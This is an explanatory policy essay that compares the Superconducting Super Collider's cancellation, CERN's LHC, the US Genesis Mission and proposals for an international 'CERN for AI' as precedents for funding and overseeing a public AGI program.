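For decades CERN hosted scientists from countries hostile to each other, such as India and Pakistan or Iran and the United States. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the laboratory suspended joint work with Russian and Belarusian institutes. At the end of 2023 its Council decided not to renew the cooperation agreements, which expired during 2024. The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because it is also an international organization. Work with the institute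 continues under restrictions.

Altmann and colleagues oppose CERN's 2024 decision to exclude Russia. They point out that CERN had excluded countries only once before, in 1993, when it shut out Serbia and Montenegro under a binding UN Security Council decision. It had no such mandate in 2024, so the member governments made the choice themselves. Russian physicists can still read what CERN publishes, but they have lost their place in the experiments unless they work through Dubna or an institute elsewhere. The Convention commits CERN to publishing its results for everybody, but not to letting everybody take part.

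### The rising price of the Super Collider

The Super Collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and collided them at 40 trillion electron volts, almost three times the energy planned for the LHC. Steering the beams would have taken about 10,000 superconducting magnets, which have to operate near absolute zero.

The Congressional Research Service (1987) estimated that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost about $4 billion and asked whether the government should support such a project. The Energy Department gave Congress a higher estimate that year, probably because it included inflation through the machine's completion.

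| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | About 2003 |

In 1989 a top Department of Energy official said that if the department could not build the Superconducting Super Collider for $5.9 billion, it was "not going to build it at all", according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993).

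The last estimate in the table came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993), the GAO's testimony, explained how the total had grown since 1991. The department had left out about $1.2 billion, including $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions, because it expected other sources to pay. Another $1.6 billion or more came from the Clinton administration's plan to spend less each year and finish three years later. These two items explain the whole increase from $8.25 billion to $11 billion. The new total did not include cost overruns, and project officials thought overruns of at least $600 million were likely.

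The department replied that it had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates. This was true, and GAO had been objecting to the practice since 1986.

The Super Collider's managers did not know what they were spending. The contractor was Universities Research Association, a nonprofit group of 79 universities, which had many physicists but no systems for managing construction on this scale. It gave low priority to the cost-control system in its contract and did not produce the first monthly report until December 1992, almost four years after it got the job. In July 1991 it signed contracts to develop magnets for $117 million more than the estimate, but it did not begin recording the difference until April 1993. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main building contractor was 51 percent over budget.

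Congress had a published budget for the collider, as it did for Apollo, but the numbers were unreliable. NASA had kept its worries about a contractor from Congress, whereas the Super Collider's managers did not have accurate information to give.

### Texas and the missing foreign money

The department chose the site through an unusually open competition. A 21-member committee from the national academies judged the states' proposals against technical and cost criteria until it reached a consensus. Eight members had ties to Universities Research Association, which also ran Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory at the center of Illinois's proposal. The other members told GAO that they also considered the Illinois site one of the very best.

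In November 1988 the energy secretary picked Ellis County, south of Dallas, as the collider's site. Texas had promised up to $1 billion plus land. The choice meant building a new laboratory, whereas a collider in Illinois could have used Fermilab's staff and existing machines. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), local politicians had read the physicists' 712-page proposal as a promise of 15,000 jobs, but once the site was chosen, most of those jobs could only go to Texas.

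The Department of Energy was also counting on $1.7 billion for the Super Collider from other countries, especially Japan. By December 1992 it had received about $15 million. The following month it told Congress it was confident of getting only $400 million by 1999. Foreign governments had little reason to pay for a machine that the United States had already designed, placed in Texas and intended to own.

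### The votes in Congress

The House easily approved the first $110 million for construction in 1989, according to The Scientist's *SSC Debate*. Later votes were much closer, and the two chambers reached opposite conclusions.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 |
| 17 June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| 3 August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
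| 24 June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The House vote against the collider in June 1992 surprised both sides. A few days earlier, opponents had counted fewer than 200 votes for their side, according to AIP (1992). The House had just narrowly rejected a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget, and members were nervous about voters who wanted less spending, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The Senate voted to keep funding the collider, and the House agreed in September. The two chambers settled on $517 million for the next year, less than the $650 million the president had requested.

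In 1993 the House voted against the collider again, by a larger margin. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reported that the House saved the space station by one vote in the same week. The Senate restored the collider's full $640 million, so a conference committee from both chambers had to find a compromise. House Speaker Thomas Foley kept the collider's opponents off the committee, which then approved all the money.

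This tactic angered the House. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, asked whether members would let "a small group of appropriations conferees" sabotage them. On 19 October the House sent the bill back with instructions to end the project. Two days later the committee agreed to spend the $640 million on closing it down. President Clinton signed the bill at the end of the month and called the decision "a serious loss", according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

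The often-quoted figure of $2 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider includes what Texas paid. GAO expected the total investment to reach about $1.6 billion by the end of September 1993, while AIP put it at more than $2 billion with Texas's share. The money paid for almost 15 miles of tunnel and about a fifth of the collider. In March 1994 the Energy Department estimated that closing the project would cost another $568 million, not counting a claim by Texas for its investment, according to GAO (1994).

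The budget deficit was probably the most important reason the House rejected the collider, since a spokesman for the laboratory itself said the project had become "a symbol for cutting the budget deficit". Observers at the time also pointed to the large class of new House members who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 new members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, but the House would have easily rejected it without them. Few members attacked the science. Boehlert called it good science that the country could not afford.

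*Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice 2011) adds that the end of the Cold War had removed national prestige as a reason to pay for large scientific projects. Prestige had been Apollo's main support. The space station also lost its Cold War purpose and had many of the same cost problems, but it survived, partly because it provided more jobs in more places.

### The Large Hadron Collider

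After the Super Collider was canceled, the LHC was the only candidate for a new high-energy proton collider. CERN could put it in a tunnel about 27 kilometers around, dug in the 1980s for an earlier collider, LEP. Without that tunnel the LHC would probably never have been built, according to *FCC-ee* (2019), a paper in favor of CERN's next collider. The tunnel let CERN build the LHC without raising its annual budget, and LEP had already brought 1,500 physicists to the laboratory.

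Even so, Germany and Britain held up the decision in 1994 until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay extra. The Council approved the LHC on 16 December 1994, but to save money, the first stage would have only two-thirds of the main magnets. CERN then sought contributions from non-member countries and got them from Japan, India, Russia, Canada and the United States. American physicists had lost their own collider, and in 1997 the Energy Department recommended spending more than $531 million on the European one, according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018).

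In December 1996 the Council agreed to build the whole machine in a single stage and finish in 2005. It also reduced every member's contribution by several percent, because Germany wanted to save money while it was paying for reunification. In return, it allowed CERN to borrow.

The LHC's budget was 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and 210 million toward the experiments. In 2001 a review found that CERN would need another 480 million for the accelerator and 50 million for the experiments, a total increase of 19 percent. CERN's member states were angry and asked an outside committee to examine its management, but they did not cancel the LHC. CERN cut other research, borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank and moved the completion date to 2007.

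The first protons went around the LHC's ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Several tons of helium escaped from the cooling system, and the pressure damaged dozens of magnets. CERN published a first account of the causes within a month. Repairs took more than a year, and the LHC then ran at about half its intended energy for safety. That energy was enough for two teams to announce on 4 July 2012 that they had found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the theory physicists had developed since the 1960s. The accelerator cost about 4.6 billion Swiss francs, including the cost of CERN's own staff, which the original budget left out.

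### Treaty money and yearly money

CERN's treaty only partly explains why it fared better than the Super Collider, which had to survive a vote every year. The treaty is usually credited with giving CERN long-term funding, but the Council still adopts a new budget every year, and member states can leave. Any state could withdraw after the treaty's first seven years. Under the 1971 text, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the state gives notice, unless the state has agreed to a longer minimum period. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later returned.

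The main difference is how hard it is to stop a single project. The Super Collider needed a majority in both chambers of Congress every year, and the House could end it by refusing to compromise. Congress could also cancel the collider and keep Fermilab, so American physics as a whole was not at stake. At CERN, changing an approved program requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. A government that dislikes a project in the basic program can complain, or it can leave the organization and lose its place in everything else. In 1996 Germany was unhappy about the cost and secured a reduction in contributions for all members.

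Steady contributions also gave CERN a fairly predictable income, so when the LHC's cost rose, CERN could finish it later. The Super Collider could not be delayed in the same way. Its laboratory calculated that with $650 million a year in federal money, the project would need another 18 months and $570 million. At $550 million a year, it could never be finished, because overhead and inflation would eventually consume most of the money. The administration's 1993 plan would have provided about $550 million a year for three years.

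In January 1993, the energy secretary asked Congress to provide all the remaining federal money for the collider, $5.5 billion, in one year. This would have given the collider more security than the LHC ever had, but Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and was not going to pay for ten years of physics in advance. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* had predicted in April 1992 that funding would become more secure as the investment grew, but the House first voted to stop the project ten weeks later.

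Yearly votes alone do not explain the Super Collider's cancellation, since Apollo and the Human Genome Project also depended on them and finished. Apollo had the Soviet Union as a rival, and the genome project cost a few hundred million dollars a year and kept roughly to its budget. The LHC also put less strain on its sponsors than the Super Collider did. The LHC's cost rose by 19 percent after approval, while the Super Collider's rose by a third between 1991 and 1993 and had more than doubled since 1987. CERN's members might have been less patient if the LHC's cost had doubled, and it would probably have cost much more if CERN had needed to dig a tunnel for it.

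### The next collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider in a new tunnel 90.7 kilometers around, compared with 87 kilometers for the Super Collider that Congress abandoned. The machine would first collide electrons with their antiparticles to study the Higgs boson in detail, and a proton collider could follow in the same tunnel. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about 16 billion euros.

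On 22 May 2026, after a process that drew more than 260 written submissions, the Council made the electron machine its preferred option for CERN's next big project. It has not approved construction. CERN (2026) aims to decide in 2028, also taking into account public consultations in France and Switzerland. Until then, CERN's managers have to work out a funding plan with the members, other countries and the European Union. WinFuture expected difficult negotiations in October 2026.

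CERN's process has some advantages over the American one. CERN published a feasibility study in March 2025, three years before the planned decision, and is seeking outside money before construction. But unlike the LHC, the new collider has no existing tunnel to use. It would also cost several times as much, and the CERN treaty has never had to protect a project of this size.

### The right to be wrong

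Many physicists regard the cancellation of the Super Collider as a disaster. *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?* (2010), a memoir by an accelerator physicist, calls it a mistake that set the field back by at least a decade. The timing supports this if the project could have kept to its last schedule, because a collider running in 2003 would probably have found the Higgs boson several years before the LHC did. The physicist Philip Anderson and others had hoped that canceling the collider would free money for their own fields, but *October 1993*, an American Physical Society history column, finds that it did not.

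The decision also looks poorly deliberated. One member of the House subcommittee that oversaw the money told an Energy Department witness that "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing." Members complained about the rising cost, but the government had helped cause it by providing less money each year than the schedule required. The government then paid hundreds of millions of dollars to close a project that was one-fifth complete.

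Yet elected representatives had good reasons to stop. The price had doubled, the expected foreign money had not come, and the managers could not say what the machine would cost in the end. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the project had weak economic justification and heavy special-interest support. Congress knew about the problems because its own auditors investigated them and published their findings. When the leadership tried to settle the matter in a committee without critics, the full House overruled it, an opportunity the House did not have with the atomic bomb in 1944.

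Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's most skillful defender, accepted the result. "The House was wrong, but they have a right to be wrong," he said after the October vote, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). On this view, open government worked as it should, even if the decision was bad. Any legislature that can stop bad projects can also stop good ones, and that power would be valuable if a public AGI program became dangerous or pointless.

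The worse failure came earlier, in 1989, when Congress agreed to start building the collider. Its cost estimate was then about half the eventual one, nobody had secured the promised foreign money, and the contractor had no working system for tracking costs. With a complete estimate, members could have rejected the collider before tunneling began or approved it knowing what it would cost to finish. The Department of Energy could have published the omitted costs at any time, and GAO had asked it to do so three years before Congress approved construction money.

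## The Genesis Mission, a public AI program in the United States

The Energy Department, which ran the Super Collider until Congress canceled it, now leads the Genesis Mission, a national program to use AI in scientific research. President Trump launched the program by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

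Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform", which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data the government has collected over decades. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular fields and to run AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. An agent might propose a new material, have a robotic laboratory make and test it, and use the results to choose the next one.

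On the day of the launch, the administration compared the mission to both projects that people cite as models for an AGI program. In the order, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, begins by invoking "the legacy of the Apollo Program". As in the U.S.-China commission's recommendation, the Manhattan Project seems to stand for urgency and scale here, not secrecy.

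The order calls for models that each cover one scientific field, and researchers get general-purpose models from companies, so the Genesis Mission is not an AGI program. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including in the title of the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects in that announcement are much narrower than its title may suggest. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion machine, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

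A 2025 budget law comes a little closer to funding AGI. It gave the department $150 million, available through September 2026, for work on AI models, including "self-improving" ones. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a legal analysis, points out that the department's tasks under the order match this law, although the order doesn't cite it. The law's examples are still specific uses, such as more efficient chips and new energy technologies, but anyone trying to build AGI would be interested in a reliable method for making models improve themselves.

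### Deadlines and reports

The order set the department a series of tasks for the first year.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
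| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president |

The department completed the first task. It published a list of challenges and then chose teams to work on them. It probably met the August deadline too. On 22 July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promised the first teams access to the platform, and Wilkinson counts the platform's unveiling among the first year's achievements. However, the order asked for a demonstration on a national challenge, which is harder than giving researchers access.

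Outsiders have little evidence of whether the department met the other deadlines. The order required the department to send its list of challenges to the president's science adviser, so even the published list does not show whether it arrived on time. The order does not require the department to publish its reviews of computers, data and laboratories. These deadlines are useful for managing a program, but most are not public milestones, because the department could miss one without anybody outside the government noticing.

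The ten-year goal is public, but it will be hard to tell whether the mission has reached it, because scientists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity. If AI helps them publish twice as many papers, they may not have learned twice as much. The Human Genome Project avoided this problem by setting in advance how many errors a finished sequence could contain.

Each year the energy secretary must report to the president on the platform's capabilities, the scientific results and the partnerships with companies. The order requires no report to Congress, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required a much more secretive program to keep a congressional committee fully informed.

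Congress can still ask for information. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, testified before the House science committee on 10 December 2025, just over two weeks after the launch. The mission had some support from the opposition. Representative Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, described it as a strategic effort to strengthen the country's prosperity and security (Nimitz Tech, 2025). Hearings work best when members already know what to ask. During the Apollo program, Senator Mondale needed a reporter's tip to ask about the Phillips report. A regular report to Congress would make such tips less necessary.

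### Access to the platform

The order's strictest rules cover technical content. The department must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to anyone who wants to use the platform. Outside researchers must follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports, and the department must set policies on patents and trade secrets. The platform's data can include companies' private datasets as well as public ones.

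Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that the order did not settle whether the platform would serve scientists broadly or only work that is a national security priority. The first awards suggest broad use. Of the 278 projects the department selected in July 2026, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The department says it chose them by merit review and that all winners will get access to the platform.

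Some of the participating laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The order would allow classified work alongside the open projects, and the public might know very little about it, so a published list of projects may be incomplete. The mission would still not be a classified program, because its purpose and much of its spending are public.

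The order has no equivalent of the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories put human DNA sequences online within a day. The secretary has to report publications, among other results, but no rule sets a deadline for researchers to release their data or models. Such a rule might drive away companies that contribute private data. Without one, the mission could repeat the problem that Williams found with Celera's genes, where control over data reduced later research. In August 2026, the department asked for advice on open-weight models, which shows that it is at least considering releasing some of what it builds.

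### Paying for the mission

A president can't appropriate money, so the order makes its tasks depend on funding from Congress. It repeats this condition seven times in nearly the same words. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the mission had no defined budget at its launch.

By November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to Wilkinson. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that this money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. The $5 billion therefore comes largely from the agencies' research budgets, not from a separate appropriation for Genesis.

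Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. The value of such contributions depends on how they are priced, and a company's list price may be much higher than its own costs. A consortium of companies, universities and other organizations has grown from about 40 members in July to around 70.

The department's own awards are easier to trace. The largest award in July provided $60 million over three years for using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six smaller projects, which brought the first-year total to 297.

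The administration also wanted a permanent office for the mission. In November 2025 the department created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, and in April 2026 the president requested $1.2 billion for the office for fiscal 2027. This money would have come from the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The figures below, in billions of dollars, show the president's request and the House bill's changes to it.

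| | Fiscal 2026 budget | President's request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and quantum office | none | 1.20 | none |
| Office of Science, total | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| Materials, chemistry and energy | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.78 |
| High-energy physics | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Advanced computing | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Biology and environment | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 20 May by 34 votes to 25, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). Andrew Clyde, a Republican from Georgia, proposed cutting the Office of Science's funding to the level the president proposed. The Republican chairman of the energy subcommittee strongly opposed the cut, and the committee rejected it by voice vote, the American Public Power Association reported.

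The committee also refused to let the administration transfer $4.7 billion of unspent infrastructure money to a new account for power plants and to AI and quantum work, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. The committee knew what the money was for, unlike the House subcommittee that let the War Department move money to the atomic bomb project in 1945.

The House Appropriations Committee still backed the mission. Its summary of the bill lists Genesis among the AI efforts that would get more support from the Office of Science. Members wanted to fund the work through programs they already knew, which gives them more control than a large new office would.

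On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft bill, which also has no separate budget for the new office. It recommends a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, Wilkinson reported. This is 39 percent of the $1.2 billion request, but the two figures may not cover the same things, since the request would also have helped pay for new supercomputers. The ceiling would also limit how much money the department could take from other research for Genesis.

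Neither bill has become law. The department is operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap measure, which the House passed on 1 September, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). The measure expires on 11 December 2026, a deadline that still stood on 6 December, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). Another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected it to last until February or March. If Congress passes nothing, agencies will face their third funding lapse this year.

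NASA also had to request money for Apollo every year, but Congress had endorsed the program's goal and usually gave NASA most of what it requested. The Genesis Mission may begin its second year with no budget of its own. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact and that Congress was his highest priority. He has been giving committees demonstrations and technical help for months.

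### The cost to other research

Many scientists worry that AI is taking money from the rest of science. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* accuses the administration of trying to shrink civilian research and to delay and redirect its funding. At a July hearing, Kratsios acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac. When members asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, he said he wasn't aware of the details.

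The president's budget request supports part of the complaint. The offices under Gil would have received $116 million more in total than the year before, so the department's science budget would not have shrunk. But the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum work would have left much less for everything else. The biology and environmental research program, which once helped pay for the Human Genome Project, would have lost 54 percent of its funding. Some biologists could have applied for Genesis money, but only if their work used AI.

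Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang. The budget request cannot settle this, because it shows proposed future spending, not how his office has used existing money. Congress also did not accept the proposed cuts. The House bill would restore nearly all of the money for biology and slightly increase funding for physics and materials research.

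The dispute is possible because the budget is public. Biologists could read in April how much they stood to lose, and their supporters in Congress had time to respond before the new fiscal year. They know less about the $5 billion from other agencies, because an agency can favor proposals that involve AI without cutting any program by name.

### Dual-use biology

Biotechnology is one of the fields the order singles out. Sokhansanj and Arnold expect the platform to help researchers develop drugs and prepare for pandemics. They also warn that combining large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories in one system could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. A model that can design a useful enzyme may also help someone make a virus more harmful, since both tasks can depend on how proteins work.

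The rules for such research were incomplete when the mission began. In May 2025 Trump had ordered stricter oversight of "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. His science office was supposed to replace a withdrawn policy on dangerous pathogens and revise the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers don't send hazardous sequences to the wrong customers. It also had to plan how to track risky work that receives no federal money. By December 2025 the National Institutes of Health and the Agriculture Department had stopped funding gain-of-function research, but several other tasks were unfinished.

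Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that even complete rules would leave a gap. The government can set conditions for research it funds, but it has less control over a private scientist who takes a federal model or dataset and does the laboratory work independently.

Vetting users reduces this risk only until the department releases a model's weights. The risk also varies a great deal between projects, since a model that simulates a fusion machine is unlikely to help anybody make a pathogen, and this is a good reason to decide on openness project by project. The department could publish the physics models and keep some of the biological ones available only to vetted users on the platform, while still telling the public that they exist and what they cost.

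### Authorization by executive order

The Genesis Mission is only partly a publicly authorized project. Its existence and purpose have been public from the start, but the president announced it without asking Congress first. Kennedy, by contrast, asked Congress to support the Moon landing before NASA began spending heavily on it.

Creating the Genesis Mission by executive order did not make it unlawful, because Congress had already authorized the Energy Department to do scientific research and run supercomputers, and the 2025 budget law provided money for AI models. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, an executive order can coordinate such work but cannot create new funding or legal powers. The order gives binding tasks mainly to the Energy Department, so cooperation by other agencies depends partly on what Congress lets them spend.

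The mission is weakest on approval of its cost. Congress has never voted on a total for the ten years, and the $5 billion is a sum of commitments from many budgets. Both chambers rejected the proposal for a $1.2 billion office, which would have made Congress consider the department's share of the mission as a single item. If the Senate's ceiling becomes law, it will be the clearest indication so far of how much Congress is willing to spend on the department's part of Genesis.

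The Human Genome Project also started with money from other programs, and its critics improved the plan before Congress provided most of the funding. Genesis could still develop the same way. Gil describes Genesis as a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach the intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

Until that happens, the mission depends heavily on the president. A successor could revoke the order without a vote, whereas ending a program established by law would normally require Congress to act. A president could also start a classified AGI program without a vote, using a secret directive and money from existing budgets, much as Roosevelt did with the atomic bomb. The dispute over the $1.2 billion office suggests that this would become difficult once the program needed large sums of its own, unless a few congressional leaders again agreed to hide the spending.

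## Proposals for a CERN for AI

The Genesis Mission belongs to one government. Some people want several governments to develop AI together, an idea usually called a "CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that AI researchers in Europe have been asking for one for nearly ten years. Hoos chairs the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, and Irgens is its deputy chair.

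People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different institutions. The most modest version would give academics shared computers and data for using AI in fields such as biology or climate science. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complain that earlier proposals went no further. Their employer, a Brussels research group called the Centre for Future Generations, wants a European laboratory to build trustworthy general-purpose AI.

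The most ambitious version is an international body that becomes the world's leading developer of AGI. *We can prevent AI disaster* even proposes making it illegal for anyone else to develop AGI. A politician who endorses a CERN for AI may therefore be promising anything from research grants to a global monopoly on AGI development.

### Brundage's scenario

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes how the international version might work. In his scenario, a growing group of companies and countries first designs secure chips and data centers. It then speeds up safety research and agrees on a plan for building stronger models. The group pools its resources to take AI well beyond human ability only after these steps, and then distributes the benefits around the world. Security comes first because thieves could otherwise steal each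 advance as soon as the project made it.

Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would help with security, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because the chip industry depends on them. He also wants a partnership with the European Union. The project could not leave China out for long, because China is strong in AI and Taiwan is important to chipmaking. He hopes every country will join eventually, and some could begin as observers.

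The companies would pool their computing power in small steps. One might contribute 1 percent of its computers, a second might match that, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 percent. They could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. At first they might share a data center's power supply and guards but keep their own chips. Later they could spread a single training run over several sites.

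This makes it easier to begin, but the last steps would still be hard. A company can lend out 3 percent of its computers and keep its business, but it would depend on the project's decisions once it lent out most of them. Brundage thinks companies might accept this to avoid heavy regulation or nationalization. He leaves open how they would make money from the shared technology, and expects them to need special permission under antitrust law.

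If they did join, he sees several reasons the project would overtake any single company. Each leading company has much less than half of the relevant computing power. The companies often seem surprised by one another's research results, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. The project could also switch computers from automated safety research to building models. It would take in ideas from all over the world and release only some of them.

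A big lead would let the project slow down when safety required it, which is also one of Aschenbrenner's arguments for a national project. But the lead depends on most of the strongest companies taking part. Brundage thinks a small coalition could still achieve a lot on safety and security, though it would have little room to slow down.

Brundage wants the project to meet the highest of the five security levels in a RAND framework for protecting model weights. Governments would press chipmakers to build in better protection, because AI companies desperate for chips have little bargaining power. The National Security Agency might regularly test the project's security by trying to break in. Brundage recognizes that this could make the project look like part of the American security state, or even become part of it, but he sees no better way to make it secure.

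The project would keep its weights secret and might divide up its research methods so that one leaker could not reveal everything. Its existence and purpose would be public. Brundage argues that hiding them would keep the designers from getting outside criticism and make other countries suspect a race. Outside scientists could study the strongest models on site or through special interfaces, and the project would publish some scientific breakthroughs along the way. Brundage also wants a public debate about how much risk to accept, such as whether to take a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. At the end, people everywhere would get remote access to the models, and the project might release the weights of weaker ones.

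Military use is one of the questions Brundage is least sure about. He defines the project as civilian but considers letting it do defensive military work. He also concedes that the project might fail like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because it began in companies and very few firms can make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

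### A blueprint for Europe

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, presents a design for a European laboratory. The plan is less ambitious than Brundage's and much more specific. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. That estimate comes from the center's 2024 report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues). Most of the money would come up front from the EU, national governments and companies. Later, the laboratory could also license its models and rent out spare computing capacity.

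Even this sum is modest by the industry's standards. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently succeeded with relatively few resources. This is better evidence that a European laboratory could catch up than that it could lead. They also point out that AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would need a lot more money soon after the first funding ran out.

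The proposed institution would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships with industry, set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could accept private money and sell products. Setting it up would also be quicker than negotiating a new treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, was running ten months after it was first proposed, whereas CERN, which was founded by treaty, took almost five years.

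The blueprint describes in detail how employees would work, but not how many there would be. It follows the model of ARPA, the American defense research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Program directors would spend three months defending their plans before independent experts. Those who succeeded would get five to seven years and a fair amount of freedom to hire people and award grants. It would be enough if one program in ten met its goal. At least a quarter of the resources would go to basic research, such as finding out how AI models reach their answers.

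The laboratory would have to pay competitive salaries, which a Joint Undertaking is allowed to do. Petropoulos and colleagues treat EuroHPC, which chose stricter employment rules and had only 36 employees in 2023, as a warning.

The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to non-sensitive work. A country's votes on the governing board could depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. Companies could advise the board but not sit on it. A country that shared technology without permission could lose its membership.

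Each research program would belong to one of two security tiers. Lower-tier work would usually take place in a network of universities and companies across Europe. The upper tier would cover dual-use research, such as AI for cybersecurity, and in-house teams would do nearly all of it at a secure site.

The laboratory would handle finished models under a separate rule with three stages. It would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to approved companies. If models became more dangerous still, it would keep the weights to itself and let customers use the models only through its own service.

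Under this plan, staff would need a security reason to withhold information, and hiding it without one could end a program. The laboratory would publish safety assessments and disclose the capabilities of models still in training. But because of the rule on weights, it would publish less of its best work as it became more successful.

### What the European Union has set up

In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea by proposing a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*.

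The Commission's answer to that promise is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE links existing facilities instead of building a new one. The Commission launched it as a "virtual institute" on 3 November 2025 with €107 million, and it will also draw on €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches 'RAISE' to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*). Together, these sums are a little over 2 percent of the blueprint's minimum budget. Of the €107 million, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training (CDE Almería's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). In June 2026 RAISE was still a pilot, and the Commission was seeking scientists for its advisory board (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts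 for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

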